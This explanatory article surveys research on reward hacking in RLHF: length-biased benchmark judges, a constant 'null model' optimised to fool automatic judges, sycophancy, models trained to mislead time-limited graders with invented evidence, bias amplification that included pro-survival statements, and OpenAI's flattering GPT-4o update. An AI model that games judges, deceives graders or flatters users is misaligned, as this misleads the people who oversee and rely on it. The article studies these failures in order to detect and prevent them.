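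AlpacaEval, another automatic benchmark, has 805 instructions and uses a version of GPT-4 to estimate how often a model's answers beat those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, report that its rankings correlated at 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's. Yet they could raise the baseline model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% just by asking it for detailed answers instead of concise ones.

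They corrected for this with a regression much like Arena's style control:

log-odds of winning = (a − b) + g tanh(L/s) + instruction term

Here a and b are the strengths of the model and the baseline, L is the difference in length between their answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra paragraph matters less than the last. The final term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the equation, Dubois and colleagues set L to zero and calculate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

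After the correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two requests. The correlation with Chatbot Arena rose to 0.98, although with 38 models an increase of that size could be chance (p = 0.07). The models that lost the most places were open-source ones trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the idea that those models' developers had been exploiting the judge's preference for length.

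### The same answer to every question

Length control doesn't protect a judge from other weaknesses. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered a "null model", which ignores the question and always returns the same text. They designed the text to confuse the judge about what it was comparing. Without using the benchmarks' own questions, they then improved the text by keeping changes that raised the judge's score.

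| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| ArenaHard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Human raters would presumably have given the text no wins. Length control raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because it was short.

This was a deliberate attack on a 2023 judge, and ordinary training might never find anything like it. Simpler attempts failed, and when the null model only praised its own accuracy and completeness, its win rate stayed below 1%. But the experiment shows that a benchmark can track human votes closely across honest entries and still give top marks to a worthless one. Zheng and colleagues also warn that a determined cheat could produce answers that are much harder to detect.

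### Small preferences made larger

Reward models also depart from human preferences when nobody is attacking them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers, increasing one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, as did four reward models and three large language models acting as automatic judges.

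On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so the reward model clearly favored features that people slightly disliked. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time, and more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. Some of this disagreement is probably noise in the human verdicts, since the two answers in a pair were often about equally good.

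The average also hides differences between features. Reward models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, but people chose it nearly as often. Reward models were also close to people on sycophancy, but automatic judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Part of the cause is in the training data. In 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models, when only one answer had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Raters may have had good reasons, since an answer with technical terms may also be more precise. But the data records only which answer won, not why, so a reward model can learn to reward the jargon itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues think reward models turn slight patterns like these into strong preferences.

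### When a model's own answers bias the data

Raters often compare answers written by the model being trained, so that model affects what the reward model learns. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model to demonstrate this danger in *Alignment Tampering*. When a prompt contained "can you", this model gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't.

GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In a separate check, it usually preferred answers without the word "AI", but the good answers it ranked higher contained the word. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the winner mentioned "AI", while in 0.1% only the loser did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. After training on these preferences, the share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised it to 60% without any training.

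The method also amplified sexist claims, promotion of brands such as Tesla and Nike, and statements in favour of the model's own survival. An unbiased reward model didn't prevent this, because the biased answers really were better. When Hahm and colleagues made the biased and unbiased answers equally good, the bias stopped growing.

All of this requires only a link between quality and some unwanted habit, not scheming by the model. Hahm and colleagues created that link on purpose, and they say whether it arises naturally is an open question. Even an uncommon link might be enough. When only 5% of an otherwise ordinary set of comparisons had the pattern, best-of-n sampling amplified the bias about as much as it did with the original set.

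### A habit that readers dislike

Some habits are harmless in one answer but irritating when they are everywhere. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language processing. Its frequency rose from 0.13 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. It was even more common in papers that OpenAI's models wrote from real titles and abstracts.

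Two of the researchers labelled examples of the phrase without knowing which year they came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses. They seldom agreed on which ones were annoying. They had also begun the study because the phrase already annoyed them, so other readers may be more tolerant.

Raters in public preference datasets favoured answers with the phrase, and so did open reward models. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the cause is comparing two answers at a time. Saying what a claim does not mean can make a single answer look careful, and a rater who sees only that answer isn't affected by the repetition. The arithmetic supports this explanation. A 7,000-word paper from 2026 contains about seven uses of the phrase. If each has a one in ten chance of annoying a reader, about 52% of papers will contain at least one that does, and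 the study found that about half did. The link to training is still a conjecture, because the companies don't publish their training data.

### Which corrections have worked

The most reliable remedy is to stop optimizing early. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing movement away from the starting model gave no better gold score at a given distance than stopping there without the penalty, though they warn that this could depend on their training settings. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests that the KL divergence at which to stop should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

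Better reward models also help. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more data and more parameters improved the gold score. *RM-Bench* (2024) found less length bias in language models trained with reward models that could tell a concise good answer from a wordy bad one.

Correcting one bias at a time has had mixed results. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra examples in which a jargon-filled, vague or otherwise altered answer lost. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and overall accuracy on a standard benchmark hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% over sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% over lists, because the models had not over-rewarded either before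 and now under-rewarded both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that adding a length correction to direct preference training did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Fresh ratings should work better in theory. If a developer divides training into k rounds and fits a new reward model to new comparisons before each one, Gao and colleagues' formula becomes

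R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain is βd log k, provided that α and β stay the same from round to round and the distances add up. Hahm and colleagues tried five rounds on their biased model. The bias grew as before in the second and third, more slowly in the fourth and hardly at all in the fifth, but by then the answers were also improving more slowly. Two reward models designed to resist such biases also limited how much the answers improved. They kept the share of biased answers to 59% and 67%, but the resulting answers beat the starting model's only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third design, the share of biased answers reached 100%, but the answers beat the starting model's over 90% of the time.

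All these corrections aim to make a reward model match its raters more closely, which doesn't help when the raters are wrong. Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out that problem because their gold model is right by definition. They mention an earlier case in which people rated a simulated robot hand's attempts to grasp a ball, and the hand learned only to look as if it were grasping the ball.

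## An experiment in which graders approved more wrong answers

People can often recognize bad answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes. Wen and colleagues looked for answers that also fool people. They had graders judge answers a model gave before and after RLHF, on tasks with known solutions. Their experiment is the most direct comparison of graders' reactions with correctness so far, although other researchers have since found serious flaws in part of it.

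### Three rewards

The experiment separates three scores, which Wen and colleagues call rewards. *True correctness* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *human rating* is the verdict of a grader with limited time. The *training proxy* is an automatic imitation of the human rating, and it is the only score that training directly raises.

The proxy inherits graders' weaknesses, so its score and the human rating could both rise while correctness stays the same. But no human grades the model's answers during training, so a trick that works on the proxy may fail on people.

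### Reading questions and programs

The reading questions came from the QuALITY benchmark, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two answer options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, which averages 34 tests per problem.

Both tasks used models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and Deepseek-Coder for programming. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models as proxies. They trained the task-specific one on 8,525 examples of people judging answers and arguments about such passages, and the general one on 38,716 Chatbot Arena votes.

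The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they built a proxy based on how graders worked. In a pilot study, graders wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The proxy therefore gave a program full marks if it passed the two easiest APPS tests for that problem. Its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with graders' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between graders (0.63).

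Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to grade the reading answers and 20 to grade the programs. After a trial with ten items each, they dismissed those who were careless, cheated or agreed with everything, which left 35 reading graders and 10 program graders. Graders had three minutes for each reading answer and ten minutes for each program, and they didn't know whether the model had produced it before or after training. They stated their confidence that the answer was right in steps of 25%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, the pay ranged from $1 for a fully confident mistake to $9 for a fully confident correct verdict.

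At 250 words a minute, a grader could read only about a fifth of an average passage in three minutes.

### What happened to the verdicts

The graders judged answers to 250 questions per task. In all three conditions, they approved more answers after the models were trained, but the share of correct answers barely rose.

| Condition | Change in approval | Graders' error rate | False positive rate |
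|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific proxy | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general proxy | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Before the model was trained on the task-specific proxy, graders accepted 41% of its wrong reading answers. Afterwards they accepted 65%, and their overall error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

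The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the comparison is between two wrong answers to the same question. With about 100 such questions per condition, a rough calculation puts the true increase between 11 and 38 points for the task-specific proxy and between 5 and 32 for programming.

Graders used their full three minutes on the reading answers both before and after the model was trained. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the increase. Between 71% and 90% of graders, depending on the condition, made more mistakes after training, so the effect wasn't due to a few gullible people. The programming result is the weakest statistically, with only ten graders and a p-value of 0.049.

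### What the models had learned

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. One question asked about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals. The untrained model defended the wrong answer with vague remarks about savings, while the trained model used a made-up quotation full of dollar figures and percentages. The grader wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was correct. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The untrained model sometimes began by arguing for one option and ended by arguing for the other, which made its errors easier to spot.

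The trained programming model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that graders look for first. In one problem, a cinema clerk has to give change to a queue of customers. The untrained model's program looked back at the two previous customers without checking that there were any, and a grader spotted this at once. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it included the check and passed all five tests its grader wrote.

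As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on true correctness instead of a proxy, and graders judged the answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the proxies. The reading model's arguments were unconvincing, since its training hadn't rewarded good arguments, and many graders chose "unsure". The control suggests that the proxy rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong answers more persuasive.

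### Could the model have found the right answer?

The most serious objection concerns the reading task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and reran the training. The resulting model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They found that the code had cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and in 86% to 88% of cases it found too little information to answer the question. At that rate, a perfect reader who guessed whenever the information was missing would be right only about 56% of the time. The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the options and the argument but none of the passage, so it couldn't tell real quotations from invented ones.

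Correctness could therefore barely improve, which left the model little to learn except persuasion. If the control run used the same shortened passages, its correctness on the reading task must also have improved only slightly.

Wen and colleagues described their method as a standard RLHF pipeline. An appendix to their paper lists the inputs at each stage of training and doesn't mention the passage, but the main text never discusses this omission. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen explained that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other help, such as a tool that checked quotations.

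Wen's team also replied that flawed rewards were a deliberate part of the design, that popular training software often shortens texts, and that people in a hurry can't check a long article. The last point is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since the graders had only three minutes. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer the question, because a company training a model to answer questions about documents would normally show it the full text.

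Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general proxy, but gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

This shows that RLHF with a reward model fitted to human preferences can make a model much more accurate if the model has the information it needs. It doesn't show that the remaining wrong answers were less persuasive, because no people graded them. When the researchers kept their other changes but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near 50% but no longer fell, so their summary shouldn't attribute the original decline entirely to the missing text. They also define reward hacking as a rising proxy score with falling accuracy, but graders could become easier to fool even while accuracy stays flat.

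A more accurate model can be safer overall even if each of its mistakes is harder to spot. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the corrected run, and the false positive rate rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original one. Out of 100 answers, graders would accept about 24 wrong ones before training and 20 afterwards. But they would catch only about 8 wrong answers instead of 27, so a developer who relied on their verdicts would have far fewer known mistakes to learn from.

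### How far the programming result goes

This criticism weakens the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which Chandna and colleagues consider less extreme than the cuts to the reading passages. It also limited programs to 384 tokens. This might have encouraged dense code, which could partly explain why the trained model's programs were hard to read. Nobody has repeated this part of the experiment without the limits.

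The experiment's proxy is also unusually narrow. Rewarding a model for passing two easy tests gives it no incentive to handle hard cases, and developers who train models on code can run far more tests than that. The result is therefore weak evidence about how companies train programming models today. It is more informative about work without an answer key, where the proxy imitates human judgments and is necessarily as shallow as they are. The graders' verdicts closely matched the two-test rule, which suggests that ten minutes of expert review caught little more than a couple of easy tests would.

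The models were small even for 2024, and the graders could only mark answers right or wrong. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that more capable graders or more detailed feedback might change the outcome.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later comparison, measured misleading language instead of wrong answers. It reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase on the baseline. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). On political questions, the increases were modest, ranging from about 4% for paltering to about 10% for weasel words.

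### Time and expertise

Both sides of this dispute agree that people miss errors, so later researchers have looked for ways to help them. Wen and colleagues tried an automatic detector called a probe, a small program that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probe had recognised flawed code almost perfectly when it came from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on their own models.

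Later studies of human graders used stronger models, but none repeated the comparison before and after RLHF, so they measure how well people catch errors but can't show whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch.

Giving graders more time may not stop them from approving wrong answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people about seven minutes per question to work out whether an OpenAI model was right about law, medicine or the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question the model as much as they liked, and they knew it was usually but not always correct. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting its first answer every time.

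Each person faced exactly one question on which that first answer was wrong. Only 72 of the 192 people got it right in the end, and the other 62% failed to correct the mistake. Some of the 72 were lucky, because in 20 cases the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 cases people did what the researchers had hoped, noticing contradictions in the model's replies or piecing together the answer from several of them.

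In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, after doing their own research online.

Expertise doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code stating what should be true at a certain point in a program. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Their false positive rate of around 51% was slightly higher than the 47.9% in Wen's programming task after training, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

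People can also notice a mistake without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI's rating was wrong, hardly more often than when it was right (17%).

### Evidence helps more than a verdict

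Fact-checking can be more accurate when people and an AI divide the work. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check the facts in 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But people did better than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

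Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of showing the fact-checker's work to people judging these difficult sentences. Only showing search results and quotations from web pages, with no reasoning or verdict, clearly helped. This raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and left it about the same when the fact-checker was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy with quotations and majority votes for the difficult sentences.

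The advantage disappeared when Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped, and showing the fact-checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate. Practice had improved accuracy more than most of the assistance had. This is encouraging for companies that employ the same graders for months, but of little use to a public voting site.

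### Arguments from both sides

Another approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model's first answer was wrong, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall.

Debate did better in a larger experiment with a stronger model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. By design, about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued over a specific claim in three short turns each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single copy argued for one answer while the judge asked questions, which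 was meant to resemble ordinary RLHF grading. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is real but modest. Going by the percentages, 92 people judged the debates, and with that many judges a score of 57.6% isn't reliably better than guessing. The final nine-point gap between the two groups could also be due to chance. The main evidence for debate is therefore that it corrected people who had started out wrong. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy further, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another didn't improve accuracy.

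Written critiques are a simpler aid. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), mathematicians and other qualified judges graded AI-written proofs using lists of possible problems generated by OpenAI's o4-mini. They reported that the lists made them faster and more accurate, but this is only their impression and could be wrong.

Tests with language models as judges suggest that critiques help when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles. In three of five pairings, adding a critic to the solver's own arguments cut the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 points, without making it reject many more correct solutions. A single critique helped almost as much as a longer exchange. In the other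 two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and adding it did not change the judge's accuracy. Those judges also checked the solutions themselves much less often when they had a critic's opinion to read.

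## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and then chosen it because test users liked it. Four days after the rollout began, the company started to withdraw it because it flattered people too much. Unlike Wen and colleagues' graders, who judged answers to questions with known solutions, ChatGPT's users were often judging replies about their business plans, quarrels and health, and had no easy way to check whether a reply was good.

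OpenAI explained the episode twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared within days, and a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. That November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added details in a *New York Times* article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The newspaper had interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

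### How HH won

For each update, OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to the training process separately and then combine them. In April they trained many candidate versions in slightly different ways, hoping to improve science, coding and what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call fuzzier traits, such as intuition. OpenAI used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow the candidates to a handful, then gave these to small groups of users in an A/B test. A version that employees came to call HH won.

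| Check | What it measured | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Among the highest scores |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels in use | "Slightly off" |
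| Sycophancy test | | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

Before launch, staff test a model by hand in what they call a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did this at OpenAI. A team member told the newspaper that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI says it had to choose between good test results and "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It went with the test results, and later called that the wrong decision.

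The company and the newspaper differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. But in OpenAI's account the company missed the problem, while in the employees' account some staff identified it and others overruled them.

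The A/B test was a poor check on HH because OpenAI had trained the model to earn more thumbs-ups, and thumbs-ups were also one of the test's measures. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not what the model had learned to do to earn the thumbs-ups. If it had learned to please users in undesirable ways, that behavior would also have helped it in the test.

### Five days in April

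OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users started complaining at once. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying examples. In one, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

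By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

### Thumbs-up as a reward

OpenAI trains GPT-4o on several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This seems reasonable because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

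An invented example shows how adding a reward can reverse what training teaches. Suppose that flattery lowers an answer's main reward by 0.5 and raises its thumbs reward by 1. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, flattery changes the total by

w − 0.5(1 − w) = 1.5w − 0.5

When w is 0.3, the change is −0.05, so training slightly discourages flattery. When w is 0.4, the change is +0.10, so training encourages it. Training repeats this small effect many times, so a modest change in the weights can change behaviour a lot. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

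OpenAI's "early assessment" of the cause was that several changes, including ones to memory and the use of fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

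Hill and Valentino-DeVries are firmer about the cause. They write that teams examined the ingredients of HH and "discovered the culprit", which was training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. This may be what employees concluded after the May account, or a simpler version of that account's finding. OpenAI could settle the question by retraining HH without the thumbs reward and comparing sycophancy in the two versions, but neither of its accounts reports doing this.

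Some of the flattery may have come from the system prompt rather than the ratings. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts used before and after the rollback. The first told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the second told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, also said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

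OpenAI had been training on users' preferences before April. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a *Wall Street Journal* report (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), describes a method that employees called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the ones they preferred. People involved in the training credited this method for much of the model's popularity. But prerelease versions that relied heavily on it showed little improvement on internal tests of science, reasoning and other subjects. Some staff warned that overusing users' preferences could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

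That is the closest thing to a before-and-after quality measure in any public account of GPT-4o's training, but it comes from unnamed people and includes no figures. Science and reasoning tests would also miss many real improvements, such as clearer explanations, so they don't show that the model learned only charm from users' preferences.

### Why test users liked it

OpenAI blames its focus on short-term feedback, which didn't account for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Goldman's experience fits this explanation. ChatGPT called the journalist's outline ideas "amazing", "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". Goldman admits that this felt good until the journalist began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever call an idea second-rate. A thumbs-up records the pleasure of the first compliment but misses the doubt that builds after many more. Similarly, one "rather than" in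 a research paper looks fine, and the phrase only becomes annoying when it is repeated.

Test users also saw only their own conversations. After the release, people posted theirs on social media and could see ChatGPT telling everybody they were brilliant, which made the praise worthless. Some deliberately asked it about terrible ideas, which few people using a chatbot for real work would do. Similarly, few judges in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests typed something bizarre, although that was among the best ways to expose a machine.

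A third possibility is that the users who raised the test results and the users who complained were different people. An A/B test compares averages. Suppose 50% of users return the next day with the old version and 51% with HH. With 100,000 users in each group, that gap is about five times what luck would typically produce, so a company would call it a clear win. But the result would be the same if flattery brought back four extra users in every hundred and drove away three. Among 500 million people, three in a hundred is 15 million, enough to fill social media with complaints.

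If that explanation is right, most users may never have minded HH. OpenAI says it spent the weekend monitoring usage and feedback, but it published no numbers, so nobody outside the company knows whether thumbs-ups fell after the release or stayed high while complaints grew. If they stayed high, OpenAI withdrew a model that users were still rating well, because it had come to trust other evidence more than those ratings.

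### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Researchers already knew that ratings can favour flattery. Georgetown Law summarises a 2023 study in which Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. Models of human preferences often scored a well-written answer that affirmed the misconception above a more accurate one that contradicted it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI launched HH without such a test.

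Unlike a factual question, a quarrel with a friend usually has no right answer to compare a model's response with. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used votes from r/AmITheAsshole as a partial substitute. On this Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers gave 11 language models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts in which the verdict had gone against the writer. On average, the models affirmed what the writer had done in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes a post by someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

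Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum, which had again sided against the writer. They then read a randomly assigned reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the forum. In the first experiment, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. In the second, they told some participants that a person had written it. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half used a sycophantic model that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and half used a non-sycophantic one.

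The table shows how much higher or lower the sycophantic group's answers were, on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varied source (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
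| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the flattering advice as better, trusted it more and were more willing to seek it again. They also felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise or change. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received the less flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering advice.

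Sycophancy has a moderate effect on rated quality. Based on the margin of error in the live-chat experiment, a random participant in the sycophantic group would give a higher rating than a random participant in the other group an estimated 59% of the time. On Arena's scale, that is a lead of roughly 64 points, which is larger than the gap between the first and tenth models on its text ranking. OpenAI's A/B tests would easily detect a preference a tenth as large.

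The endorsement itself, rather than its tone, influenced people. A warm tone had no significant effect on how right they felt or on their willingness to make amends, and little effect on their ratings. Arena's voters slightly favour answers with a positive tone, but removing the exclamation marks from a sycophantic answer would probably leave most of the harm. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned Goldman in 2025 that a developer who trains a model not to flatter might instead teach it not to flatter "when it'll be obvious".

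Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This helps explain why HH did well in testing, since a user who mistakes flattery for an honest opinion has good reason to press thumbs-up. The users who complained had recognised the flattery.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The figures therefore compare endorsement with disapproval, and part of the gap may reflect how much people dislike being told they were wrong. The gap between HH and the version before it was presumably much smaller. The experiments also measured willingness to return only by asking people after one session, and some of them might have tired of the flattery, as Goldman did.

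In the live chats, no forum had decided who was right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in an earlier version of the paper that they had deliberately asked about ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts. Participants were assigned to models at random, so the two groups should have been equally at fault on average, and the one-point difference in how right they felt came from the models. But the difference doesn't show which group judged itself more accurately, because some of the people who felt less inclined to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The first two experiments had independent verdicts, so they are better evidence that sycophancy leads people to misjudge themselves.

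### The promised rules and the return of GG

In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Under the first promise, the testers' doubts could have stopped HH in April, but the promise still depends on the company's willingness to reject a popular model. In July, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged outside checks of them.

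OpenAI's rollback restored GG, an update from late March that was also sycophantic, though less so. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. It remained the default until August.

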